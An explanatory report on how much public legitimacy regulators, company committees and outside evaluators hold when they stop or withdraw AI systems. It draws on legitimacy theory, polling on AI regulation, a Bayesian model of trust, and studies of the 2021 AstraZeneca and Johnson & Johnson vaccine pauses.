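# Public legitimacy of bodies that override or shut down AI systems

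## Who can stop an AI system, and what legitimacy means

A body that can stop an AI system has legitimacy if the public accepts its right to decide, even when people dislike the decision. Such bodies include government regulators, safety committees inside AI companies and outside organisations that test models. Their work is preventive, which makes acceptance hard to earn. People who used the system feel its loss at once, but nobody can show them the accident that the intervention prevented. Outsiders may also be unable to tell a well-judged intervention from a false alarm, meaning an intervention against a system that was not dangerous. The question is whether using the power increases or reduces public acceptance of the body.

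Researchers have measured public legitimacy much better for courts, drug regulators and central banks than for bodies that can stop AI systems. No known survey has polled a public before and after an authority ordered an AI system off the market, so most of the evidence comes from other fields.

### The bodies and their powers

An oversight body is any public authority, body within a company or outside evaluator whose decision stops or restricts an AI system, or can directly lead to that result. Public authorities act under statute. In March 2023, for example, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked its chatbot ChatGPT in Italy for about a month. Such a binding decision is a stop order. The 2026 government order concerning Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 was also a stop order.

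A developer's internal oversight body acts under company rules. For example, OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee with authority to delay a model's release. A developer's own decision to halt the training, testing or release of its system is called a pause. A third-party evaluator is part of neither the government nor the company. METR, a non-profit research organisation in California, tests developers' models for dangerous capabilities and reports on them, but it needs the developer to grant access to unreleased models.

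Only the public authority can compel a company to act, and it can enforce its orders through fines and the courts. A company committee can bind the company's own engineers for as long as the board lets it, but it has no power over competitors. An evaluator can only advise, though a law or contract can give that advice force by making release conditional on a clean report.

The actions vary a good deal in reach. An override, at the mild end, replaces or reverses what a system does without switching it off. For example, Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like panel that the company set up to review its content moderation, can reverse the removal of a single post. A body may go further and disable one feature, bar one age group or country, suspend the system for a time, or withdraw the model altogether. Withdrawal also affects people who have never heard of the model but use products that other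 firms built on it. Halting a training run is also drastic, but it takes nothing from current users, so the public may hardly notice it.

How far a body can use its powers depends on both its legal and its actual independence. Legal independence is protection written into law, such as fixed terms, separate funding and limits on dismissal. Actual independence is the freedom to decide against the industry or the government in practice. An agency head whom no minister can dismiss may still rely on the companies for test data and staff, which can lead to capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. A company committee with no legal protection might still block a launch because the chief executive supports the committee.

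### The right to decide, and the belief in it

An invented case helps distinguish the meanings of legitimacy. Suppose a national AI agency orders a company to withdraw Dosewise, an assistant that two million people use to manage their medicines. Testers have found that it occasionally recommends dangerous doses. Nobody is known to have died, and users overnight lose a tool they liked.

Legitimacy in the normative sense concerns whether Dosewise users ought to accept the order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) sets out the main accounts of it. The philosopher Joseph Raz's account fits an expert regulator best. He held that an authority is justified if the people under it are more likely to do what they already have reason to do by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. Dosewise users have every reason to avoid a poisonous dose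 but no means of testing the software, which the agency can test. On Raz's account its order therefore binds them, provided that the agency really is better at spotting such faults. If it raised one false alarm after another, Raz would call its authority effective but not legitimate, even if everyone went on obeying. John Rawls held that legitimacy requires less than justice, so an institution can be legitimate and still act unjustly. The agency may therefore have had the right to decide about Dosewise even if its decision was wrong.

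The sociological sense of legitimacy goes back to Max Weber. He considered power legitimate when the people involved in it believed it was, and he traced that belief to tradition, a leader's charisma or trust in legality. A new AI agency has no tradition and is unlikely to have a very charismatic leader, so its legitimacy would have to rest on legality. Weber thought the belief worth studying because it produces steadier behaviour than self-interest or habit does.

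Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, judged Weber's influence on this subject "an almost unqualified disaster". If legitimacy is only belief, he argued, the powerful can manufacture it by persuasion, and the collapse of the communist regimes in 1989 was a failure of public relations. Social scientists who accept this definition also cannot explain why people withdraw their acceptance when they do. Beetham argued instead that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs. In his example, British voters still believed that elections should represent them, but the electoral system produced results further and further from the votes cast. In his view, the system lost legitimacy before the public acknowledged any loss, and without any change in what people believed.

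He replaced Weber's single criterion with three levels, and the Dosewise order can be put to each:

- *Rules.* Did the statute give the agency power to withdraw a product, and did the agency keep to it? If not, the order is illegitimate in the plain legal sense.
- *Justification.* Do agency and public share beliefs that support the statute? People must see a valid source of authority, suitably qualified officials and a general interest that the power serves. Where those are missing, Beetham spoke of a legitimacy deficit.
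- *Consent.* Have those subject to the power done something that their society treats as agreeing to it, such as voting or signing a contract? For an unelected regulator this is the hardest level to satisfy. The nearest things are the election of the parliament that created it and a licence application in which a company accepts its conditions.

Oversight bodies differ from one another at the second level. A public authority can cite a statute as the source of its power, but it may lack people who understand the models. A company committee or an evaluator often has those people but no statute. Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that procedures like those of Meta's Oversight Board can make a company's decisions less arbitrary but cannot explain why the company should hold the power in the first place. Abiri is writing about power that companies exercise through AI, and a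 firm that withdraws its own product surely needs less justification than one that sets the rules of public speech. The objection is stronger when a pause removes a service that millions of people depend on.

Abiri cites Beetham for a definition of legitimacy as widespread belief that power is rightfully exercised, which is close to the definition Beetham was attacking. The slip is understandable, since anyone who studies public opinion needs a definition that surveys can measure. Beetham thought it misleading to ask people whether they find an authority legitimate, because the evidence on his three levels of legitimacy (law, shared values and consent) is public. There is a case for using both approaches to assess oversight bodies. Surveys can show whether the public accepts a body's right to decide, and Beetham's levels show whether that acceptance has a basis that could sustain it when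 the body first issues an unpopular order.

### Trust, obedience and two kinds of support

Trust is the expectation that a body will act competently and honestly on a given matter. A Dosewise user may trust the agency's testers completely and still deny that unelected officials should take a product away from adults who want it, while another may think the testers mediocre but accept that someone has to make the final decision. Trust also depends on what is being trusted. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, a preprint on attitudes to AI among 40,960 people in 24 country samples, warn against treating trust in an AI system's competence, in technology companies and in government regulators as interchangeable. But their survey question was whether AI is good or bad for humanity, so their results cannot show how people judge a body that stops an AI system.

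Compliance is even weaker evidence of legitimacy. The maker of Dosewise may withdraw the product because the fine would ruin the company, even though its managers believe the agency has no right to its power. Disobedience doesn't prove a lack of legitimacy either. In *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support*, Easton (1975) discussed surveys that measured support for the Iowa legislature partly by people's willingness to obey its laws. He noted that if the legislature had passed a law that people hated and ignored, their answers would not necessarily have meant low support for the legislature itself.

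Most later research relies on a distinction drawn by the political scientist David Easton. Specific support is approval of a body because of its recent decisions. Diffuse support is lasting loyalty that survives decisions people dislike, and Easton compared it to a reservoir of goodwill. A user who is furious about Dosewise and wants the head of the agency sacked, but who would vote to keep an agency with the same powers, has little specific support and plenty of diffuse support. Easton saw a danger that losing the first could lead to losing the second. Writing after Watergate, he asked whether Americans were moving from distrust of one president to distrust of all presidents, a very large change in attitude despite the similar wording. For the agency, the equivalent would be a move from "they got Dosewise wrong" to "nobody should be able to do this".

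Legitimacy can also be divided by where it comes from. Fritz Scharpf, in his work on the European Union, separated input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation, from output legitimacy, which comes from results that serve them. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which comes from a process in which officials work openly, answer for what they do and listen to the people affected. In the Dosewise case, an elected parliament and a consultation with patients would provide input legitimacy. Published test results and a hearing for the company would provide throughput legitimacy. Output legitimacy would come from preventing poisonings. This would be the strongest argument for the order, but the public cannot see poisonings that never occur, a problem that preventive bodies generally face.

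On Schmidt's account, the agency cannot make up in procedure for what it cannot show in results. She argued that good results can compensate for thin participation, and strong participation for poor results, but that a good process cannot compensate for a failure of either. She also argued that a secretive or corrupt process damages both. Abiri doubts that results would be enough even if people could see them. Social media platforms gave far more people the means to speak and organise, yet the public still questioned what right a few firms had to set the rules. This argument rests on one historical case, without measurement, but the case does concern algorithmic systems.

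### How researchers measure it

Surveys use roughly three sorts of question. Approval questions ask whether people like what a body has done, which measures specific support. Trust or confidence questions ask whether people trust the body or its leaders. The third sort asks whether the body should lose its powers, and is the most direct test of diffuse support.

Survey questions about confidence are the most common and the most ambiguous. Gibson, Caldeira and Spence (2003), in *Measuring attitudes toward the United States Supreme Court*, used a nationally representative survey from 2001 to test the usual question about confidence in the Court's leaders against several other measures of its legitimacy. Answers to the confidence question reflected both short-term and long-term judgements. Scholars also disagree about how to classify trust. Easton treated it as part of diffuse support, whereas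 Bartels and Kramon (2024) class trust, confidence and approval as specific support and reserve the diffuse label for support for the Court's power. The choice affects results. Two earlier researchers had found an unexpectedly close link between loyalty to the Supreme Court and agreement with its policies. Easton suspected this was because their loyalty question, on whether a court did its job impartially and competently, actually measured specific support.

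Gibson and his co-authors designed alternative questions about the Court as an institution, not its leaders. The textbook chapter *Public Opinion* explains that respondents say on a five-point scale how far they agree that, for instance, it might be better to do away with the Court if it began making decisions that most people disagreed with. Those who favour such lasting changes count as seeing the Court as less legitimate. The wording works because it includes the unpopular decisions in the question. A survey about an AI agency could easily adapt it by asking whether parliament should take away the agency's power to withdraw systems if it started withdrawing ones that most people want to keep.

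In this invented case, public approval of the agency's work falls from 58% before the Dosewise order to 36% afterwards, while the share of the public who would remove its power to withdraw products goes from 21% to 22%. The agency has become unpopular, but the public's acceptance of its right to decide has barely changed. If the share who would remove the power had risen to 45%, the same fall in approval would have come with a large loss of that acceptance. Approval figures alone are not enough to distinguish the two situations. *Public Opinion* reports that Gibson and his colleagues found little evidence that disagreement with the Supreme Court's decisions affected its legitimacy.

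A fall in approval can still damage a body, though, and stored goodwill may protect it less than the reservoir metaphor suggests. *The Underlying Structure of Political Support* (Menzner and Schweizer, 2026) followed 34,094 Germans through 29 survey waves between 2016 and 2024. Specific support swung widely and diffuse support was steadier, as Easton would have expected. But eight measures, from satisfaction with the chancellor to opposition to dictatorship, lay largely on a single scale instead of forming two separate kinds of attitude. When a person's satisfaction with the chancellor rose or fell by one standard deviation from its usual level, their trust in parliament moved the same way by 0.147 of a standard deviation in the next wave. The effect of trust in parliament on later satisfaction with the chancellor was only 0.035. Evidence that stored goodwill cushions such changes was weak,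 since people with a long record of satisfaction were barely better protected than the rest.

These effects are small, and they concern a national government and parliament, not a technical regulator. The most diffuse questions in the German panel were also about democracy and national identity, and none was about stripping a particular institution of its powers. Menzner and Schweizer add that such questions distinguish poorly between people with low support, possibly because respondents hide views that they expect others to condemn. Many respondents may also never have heard of an AI agency before its first order, so their answers to a question about abolishing it would probably reflect their feelings about government in general.

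## Whom the public trusts to control AI

Few people have seen an oversight body stop an AI system, so pollsters have asked mainly about AI regulation in general, and mainly in the United States. Large majorities of Americans want more control over AI, but majorities also doubt the government and the companies that would have to provide it. When a body issues its first stop order, the public is therefore likely to sympathize with its aim but be suspicious of the body itself.

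### The demand for control

Nearly two in three Americans think AI is moving too fast, and the figure hardly varied between pollsters in 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February, in which 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. YouGov (2026) found 65% in a poll for *The Economist* between 29 May and 1 June. In October the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research found 64%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. The Fable 5 order came between the YouGov and AP-NORC polls. These figures show no sign that it changed opinion about the pace of AI, though a comparison between different pollsters could easily miss a small shift.

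Support for slowing AI development predates these polls. In July 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72% wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up.

Americans also want the government to act. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same of promoting innovation. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll from May in which 40% of registered voters called government action on AI regulation extremely urgent and another 37% called it very urgent. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI, up from 69% in April 2025.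 Another AI Policy Institute poll, conducted on 10 and 11 June 2026, just before the Fable 5 order, found 68% in favour of formal government review.

People can want AI controlled without wanting it shut down. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September 2026, people preferred slowing AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely. Most thought the country had to develop AI faster than China. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of American adults favoured an immediate pause on developing advanced AI until it is proven safe. The two results are compatible, since a conditional pause sounds temporary and a complete stop does not. But they show that support depends heavily on wording, and the public may respond better to an oversight body that calls its order temporary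 than to one that announces a ban.

### Little confidence in anyone to provide it

In the Pew survey, 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Companies did slightly better, with 59% lacking confidence in them to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. In January 2026, 63% of registered voters told Fox News that they lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, almost the same share as in 2023. In a May CBS News survey of 2,064 adults, about two-thirds expected government policy to fail to ensure that AI is used appropriately. About four in ten Americans told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI.

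Survey questions about companies vary more in whom they cover. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans had some or a lot of trust in businesses in general to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. In a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In 2023, 82% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents did not trust technology executives to regulate AI.

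The Pew totals mask opposite shifts in the two parties. From 2024 to 2026, the share of Democrats without confidence in the government as an AI regulator rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. The president was a Democrat during the first survey and a Republican during the second. Partisanship probably explains much of this change, which suggests that people answered partly with the current administration in mind. The usual confidence question about the Supreme Court has the same weakness. The 67% is therefore a better measure of specific support for the present government than of whether Americans accept that a government may regulate AI at all.

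Surveys that ask who should be in charge give contradictory answers, partly because they offer different options. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, of whom 28% chose the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten chose no regulation. The Future of Life Institute included scientists among its options. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations took the top three places, and the companies developing AI came fourth. When CNBC and Generation Lab polled young Americans in August 2026, 40% favoured federal rules and 36% an independent expert body.

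The industry led narrowly in the Fox poll even though most people in the country distrust it. Perhaps voters who wanted a competent outsider had no such option and chose whoever seemed to understand the technology. The polls differ too much in their samples and questions to prove this, but they give some reason to think that an oversight body would start with more goodwill if the public saw it as a body of scientists rather than an arm of the administration.

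### An experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, made people choose between government and companies in a more controlled way, and not only in the United States. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country and quotas for age, gender and education. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents' agreement that AI requires regulation averaged 5.28, ranging from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China.

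The researchers then ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented options whose features vary at random. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals differed in three ways:

- *Objective.* The regulation would strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or technological innovation in AI.
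- *Mode.* Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it.
- *Level.* It would apply either nationally or internationally.

Respondents picked one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7. The proposals' features were combined at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature added to a proposal's chance of being chosen. A safety objective added 12.5 percentage points compared with an innovation objective. Government authorship added only 2.9 points compared with company authorship, and international scope added 2.9 points compared with national scope. Proposals with the less popular features still averaged above the midpoint of the rating scale, so people did not turn against regulation when a proposal lacked the features they preferred.

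Results differ widely between countries, which the pooled figures don't show. The country results are given here in percentage points. A minus sign means respondents leaned the other way, and an asterisk marks a result that is not significantly different from zero at the 5% level.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over companies | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
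| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |

Chinese respondents had by far the strongest preference for government authority and no clear preference for safety. Brazilians slightly preferred company authority. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people look to non-state bodies where the state is poorly equipped to govern complex technology. In line with this, respondents in their survey generally trusted technology companies more than their own government, especially in India and South Africa.

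The preference for government over companies is fragile in other ways. It was worth 4.6 points in policing and 3.4 in warfare, but close to zero in the workplace. It also depended on the order of the topics. Compared with the first topic, the preference was 4.0 points larger for the second and 2.9 points larger for the third. Since the overall average was only 2.9 points, this implies that people had almost no preference on the first topic they saw. The preference for safety did not depend on topic order. About four in ten respondents failed a demanding attention check, but the results were, if anything, slightly clearer among those who passed.

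Lundgren and Tallberg also compared people who combined high education, high income and a professional or managerial job with people who had none of the three. The preference for government over companies was 8.6 points larger in the first group, and the preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points smaller. They had not planned this comparison in advance, so the result needs confirmation. If it holds, the kind of people who would run an oversight body may take its authority for granted more readily than the public does, and care less about safety, the aim that most appeals to the public.

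### Why people want a power whose holders they distrust

Trust in government did not predict support for regulating AI. Among people alike in age, education, income, ideology and several other respects, those with high trust in their government scored only 0.12 points higher on the seven-point scale than those with low trust, a difference that chance could explain. Those who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity. People evidently want regulation because they think AI is dangerous, whether or not they trust their government.

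In another unplanned analysis, respondents with high trust in government favoured government over company authority more strongly than those with low trust. So if a body loses public trust, people may still want AI regulated but care less about whether the state does it.

Distrusting one candidate for controlling AI rarely means trusting another. Across the seven countries, people who distrusted government also tended to distrust technology companies. The correlation between trust in the two was 0.44, where 0 would mean no link and 1 a perfect one. Someone who distrusts both can, without contradiction, want AI controlled and have no preference for who controls it. This is roughly the position of the four in ten Americans who trust neither party on AI.

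People may also lack confidence in a regulator because they expect it to interfere clumsily or because they expect it to do nothing. Pew's question about regulating AI "effectively" covers both. Much of the American distrust in 2026 looks like the second kind. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 adults from 17 February to 20 March, in which 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Democrats were the most likely to say so, at 77%, and also had the least confidence in the government in Pew's survey. A stop order might increase confidence among people who distrust the government for being passive, but it would reduce confidence among those who expect clumsy interference. No poll has yet separated the two groups, so nobody knows their sizes.

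### What hypothetical questions leave out

People who answered these surveys lost nothing by choosing safety over "technological innovation in AI", so the 12.5-point preference for safety may overstate what people would tolerate. By February 2026 about half of American adults used chatbots, and 24% used one daily, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Withdrawing a popular model would take away something many of them use at work, which is much harder to give up than innovation in general. The surveys could also understate support for a shutdown. Lundgren and Tallberg found that the preference for safety was stronger among people who saw more risk in AI, and they compare AI with nuclear energy, where opinion has reacted sharply to events. A stop order that followed a visible accident might get more support than would be expected from surveys taken in quiet times.

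The experiment also concerned who should write the rules. Respondents did not judge a body that enforces rules against a named company, and they did not have to consider that an order might be a false alarm. They might react quite differently to a public authority's order than to a company's own pause, but the experiment cannot show whether they would. None of the questions reported here tests diffuse support as directly as the ones Gibson and colleagues designed to measure it for the Supreme Court.

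Repeating a general question around the time of a real order does not solve this problem. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans again about the amount of regulation in June and July 2026, the summer of the Fable 5 order. A respondent who thought the order was right could have answered "too little" because they wanted more orders like it, while one who thought it was a blunder could have given the same answer because they wanted proper rules instead.

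## What a single intervention does to trust

When an oversight body stops an AI system, the public gets evidence about both the system and the body. The system may be dangerous, and the body may be watchful or may carelessly stop systems without good reason. Most people can't check any of this, so they have to revise two beliefs from one event. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from new evidence, shows how the two beliefs change together.

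### Two beliefs and one order

Suppose a national AI agency orders a company to withdraw a model and gives no reason. All the figures here are invented. Before the order, the public believes there is a 50% chance that the agency is careful and a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. A careful agency stops 80% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. A careless agency can't tell them apart and stops 40% of each.

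Bayes' rule gives the public's new belief in the agency:

P(careful | stop) = P(careful) × P(stop | careful) ÷ P(stop)

The vertical bar means "given". A careful agency stops a model with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125, and a careless agency does so with probability 0.4. The public thinks both kinds of agency equally likely, so the overall probability of a stop is their average, 0.2625. After a stop, belief that the agency is careful therefore falls from 50% to 0.5 × 0.125 ÷ 0.2625, or 24%. Averaged over the two kinds of agency, the probability of stopping a dangerous model is 0.6, so by the same rule, belief that the model is dangerous rises from 10% to 0.1 × 0.6 ÷ 0.2625, or 23%.

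The agency loses trust because people thought the model was probably safe. Careless agencies stop safe models much more often than careful ones do, so an order against an apparently safe model makes the agency look careless. Later news about the model can reverse that judgement or make it harsher.

| What the public has learned | Agency is careful | Model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 10% |
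| The agency issued an unexplained order | 24% | 23% |
| It issued the order, and the model proved dangerous | 67% | 100% |
| It issued the order, and the model proved harmless | 11% | 0% |
| It issued no order | 59% | 5% |
| It issued no order, and the model proved dangerous | 25% | 100% |

An agency that cared only about its reputation would be tempted to do nothing. If it issues no order, belief in it rises to 59%, and its reputation suffers only if a danger it missed comes to light.

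An agency can regain the lost trust by publishing its evidence, but the evidence has to be fairly strong. Belief in the agency returns to its original 50% only once people think the model is about 70% likely to be dangerous. If the evidence leaves them evenly split, belief in the agency recovers only to 39%. Weak evidence can lower trust further by convincing people that the model was harmless.

The example simplifies by treating the public as one person who knows how often each kind of agency makes mistakes and believes any proof that emerges. It also assumes that opinions about the agency and the model were unconnected before the order. The public judges the agency by the outcome, although a careful agency will sometimes have good reason to stop a model that later proves harmless. The example concerns trust in the agency's competence, not its legitimacy, and leaves out whether the agency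 reached its decision fairly. It also covers only one order, whereas a second would start from the beliefs people held after the first.

The biggest simplification is the assumption that a careless agency stops too many models. Many Americans suspect their government of doing too little about AI, and they would picture a careless agency as one that rarely acts. If a careless agency stopped only 10% of dangerous models and 1% of safe ones, the same unexplained order would raise belief that the agency was careful from 50% to 87%, because a careless one would rarely have issued it. The effect of an unexplained order therefore depends on whether people suspect the agency of stopping too much or too little.

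### The AstraZeneca pause in Europe

The closest real test came in March 2021, when many European governments suspended the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine after reports of blood clots. Because public authorities imposed the suspension, it resembled a temporary stop order more than a developer's own pause, although health officials called it a pause. By 10 March the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, had received 30 reports of clots among about 5 million vaccinated people. On 18 March it concluded that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and most countries resumed using it within days.

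Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, compared vaccination in 19 countries that paused the vaccine and 9 that did not, from the third to the eighteenth week of 2021. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change over time in the countries that did not pause from the change in those that did. This removes influences that affected all the countries alike. The method works only if vaccination in the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the pause, as it had before. They also allowed for differences in vaccine supply.

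The pause was associated with only small changes in vaccine uptake, none of them statistically significant. Uptake of first doses of any COVID-19 vaccine fell by 0.52%, and uptake of both doses fell by 1.49%. First-dose uptake of the AstraZeneca vaccine itself rose by 0.56%. The P value for first doses of any vaccine was 0.86, which means that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 86% of the time.

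The fall of 0.52%, with a P value of 0.86, implies a margin of error of roughly six percentage points in either direction, so the study could have missed a moderate fall. Twelve of the 28 countries also stopped giving the vaccine to younger people from April, which could have blurred the pause's later effects, although the results held when Jain and Lorgelly left those countries out.

Another problem is that news of the pause crossed borders. If it also frightened people in the nine comparison countries, the subtraction would understate the damage. *Did the European suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine decrease vaccine acceptance* (Petersen, Jørgensen and Lindholt, 2021) used daily surveys from 10 to 16 March in eight countries, which asked people whether they would follow official advice to take an approved vaccine. Denmark, Norway and Iceland suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine on 11 March,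 and the share who said yes across the eight countries dropped by 8 percentage points after 10 March. It dropped by a further 7 points in Germany, France, Italy and Sweden after their own governments suspended the vaccine. But the study found no clear fall in Hungary, the United Kingdom or the United States, none of which suspended it. A survey reported in the University of Stirling's *AstraZeneca suspension did not impact vaccine intentions* also found no effect in the UK. The spillover was apparently strongest among countries used to sharing health information.

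The 8-point figure rests on a small baseline. About 500 people per country responded over a week, so about 70 in each country answered on 10 March, the only survey day before the suspensions. By April, acceptance had partly recovered.

### Why people kept getting vaccinated

Uptake may also hold steady while trust falls. When doses are scarce, one person's refusal frees a dose for the next person in the queue, and the number of people vaccinated hardly changes. Jain and Lorgelly accounted for supply but could not observe the length of the queue. People may also take a vaccine they have come to distrust, because they fear the disease more or want to travel.

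Opinion of the AstraZeneca vaccine worsened. Smith (2021), in *Europeans now see AstraZeneca vaccine as unsafe, following blood clots scare*, reported YouGov polls in which people in France, Germany, Spain and Italy had become more likely to call it unsafe than safe. In Denmark, *Sustained COVID-19 vaccine willingness after safety concerns over Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine* (2021) reports on 1,491 people surveyed in February and again in the second half of March. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated the safety of the AstraZeneca vaccine at 5.35 and that of the Pfizer vaccine at 8.26. Yet 89% of those who had not yet been offered a vaccine were willing to get vaccinated, the same share as in February.

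Petersen and his colleagues argue that the Danish comparison understates the damage. Acceptance had been rising across Europe since December, so an unchanged figure could hide a rise in late February followed by a fall in March. They also note that another Danish survey, which offered only "yes" and "no", found no fall, while theirs let people express degrees of agreement. The suspension may have left many Danes less sure about vaccination without changing their decision.

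A Dutch study is more useful here because it measured trust in the authorities as well as attitudes to the vaccine. De Vries, Claassen and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of the AstraZeneca suspensions on the public's vaccination intentions*, collected 2,628 survey responses shortly before the Dutch suspension and after vaccination resumed. General willingness to get vaccinated did not change significantly. Trust in the government's vaccination campaign fell by a small but statistically significant 0.2 on a five-point scale. After the suspension, willingness to take the AstraZeneca vaccine was 0.7 points lower than willingness to take COVID-19 vaccines in general. Some of that gap may have existed before, but the pattern suggests that the suspension reduced confidence in the AstraZeneca vaccine much more than trust in the government.

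Vaccination rates alone would not have shown the fall in trust. An AI regulator would face the same problem if it judged public trust in it by how many users returned to a model after a suspension, since users might return because they need the model for work.

### Prior trust and the Johnson & Johnson pause

On 13 April 2021, the United States paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six reports of a rare clot in the veins of the brain. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, made the decision together. They lifted the pause on 23 April.

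Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, ran two large web surveys that together covered the weeks before, during and after the vaccine pause. Hesitancy among the unvaccinated rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and by 0.4 points a day during it, then levelled off. The pause didn't visibly speed up the rise, but the trend is hard to interpret because eager people kept getting vaccinated, which left a more reluctant group unvaccinated.

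The second survey, with 34,284 respondents, gave people a short description of the safety problem and asked how it affected their trust in the vaccine safety system. About 34% said it increased their trust and 40% said it made no difference, which leaves about a quarter whose trust fell. Responses differed sharply between people who trusted the CDC and people who did not. Only unvaccinated respondents answered the questions about taking another vaccine, such as Pfizer's or Moderna's.

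| Reaction to the information about the pause | Trusted the CDC | Did not trust the CDC |
|---|---|---|
| More trust in the safety system | 46.6% | 19.1% |
| Less trust in the safety system | 13.3% | 51.6% |
| More willing to take a different COVID-19 vaccine | 44.4% | 12.7% |
| Less willing to take a different COVID-19 vaccine | 22.4% | 63.8% |

People who trusted the CDC tended to see the pause as a sign that the safety system was working. Most of those who distrusted the CDC saw the pause as another reason for distrust, and they extended that distrust to unrelated vaccines.

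These answers probably exaggerate the division. Respondents judged for themselves how the news had changed their minds, and someone who already disliked the CDC could use the question to say so again. Only about 5% of the people who saw the invitation took part. *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information* (Mishra and Dexter, 2024) tried to avoid the first problem by asking people to compare their present view with the one they would have held without the pause. The study surveyed 557 unvaccinated adults in two groups, neither of which was representative of the country. Nearly half reported less confidence in the safety of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, but about two-thirds reported no change in confidence in COVID-19 vaccines generally. Around three-quarters were as willing as before to take the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine.

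Europeans' reactions to the AstraZeneca suspensions also differed by prior trust. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* (Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker, 2023) uses weekly answers from more than 35,000 people in the EU. In the week after the suspensions, the share who were unlikely to get vaccinated rose by 4 percentage points. This share hardly changed among people with high trust in science. It rose by over 8 points more among people with lower trust, who accounted for almost all of the overall increase. Highly educated people showed no rise, even if they had little trust in science.

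The invented example matches this evidence on trust in the agency but not on fear of the product. If people start out 90% confident that the agency is careful, an unexplained order lowers their confidence to 74%, so they keep most of their trust. If they start at 10%, it falls to 3%. But the example also implies that people who trust the agency should worry more about the model, because they take the agency's warnings seriously. Belief that the model is dangerous rises to 50% among people with high trust and only to 12% among those with low trust. With vaccines, it was people with low trust who became more afraid.

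Two features of the vaccine cases probably explain this. Health authorities had approved and promoted the vaccines, so anyone who distrusted the authorities already had doubts about the product, and the pause confirmed those doubts. The authorities also declared within days that vaccination could resume, which could reassure people who trusted them but left others still alarmed by the pause.

### How long the harm lasted

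*Information and vaccine hesitancy* (Agosti, Toffolutti and colleagues, 2022) provides the strongest cross-country evidence of harm. It compared 17 countries that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine with 11 that did not, and estimated that suspension raised hesitancy by 5 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on which other factors it allowed for. This appears to contradict Jain and Lorgelly, but a scare that faded quickly would produce both results, because Agosti and her colleagues measured intentions in the two weeks after the suspensions, while Jain and Lorgelly counted vaccinations into May. Agosti and her colleagues also used the same EU survey as Carrieri and colleagues, which recruited people through social media, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

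Their evidence on trust is harder to use because their results and discussion describe it differently. In the results, trust in governments, the EU, drug companies and health systems reached its lowest point a few days before the main wave of suspensions, then levelled off or rose slightly. In the discussion, trust in governments and drug companies fell more steeply after the suspensions. If the first description is right, the reports of clots caused most of the fall in trust and the suspensions may even have helped, but if the second is right, the suspensions made things worse. Comparing trust before and after a suspension cannot fully separate its effect from that of the alarming news that usually precedes it.

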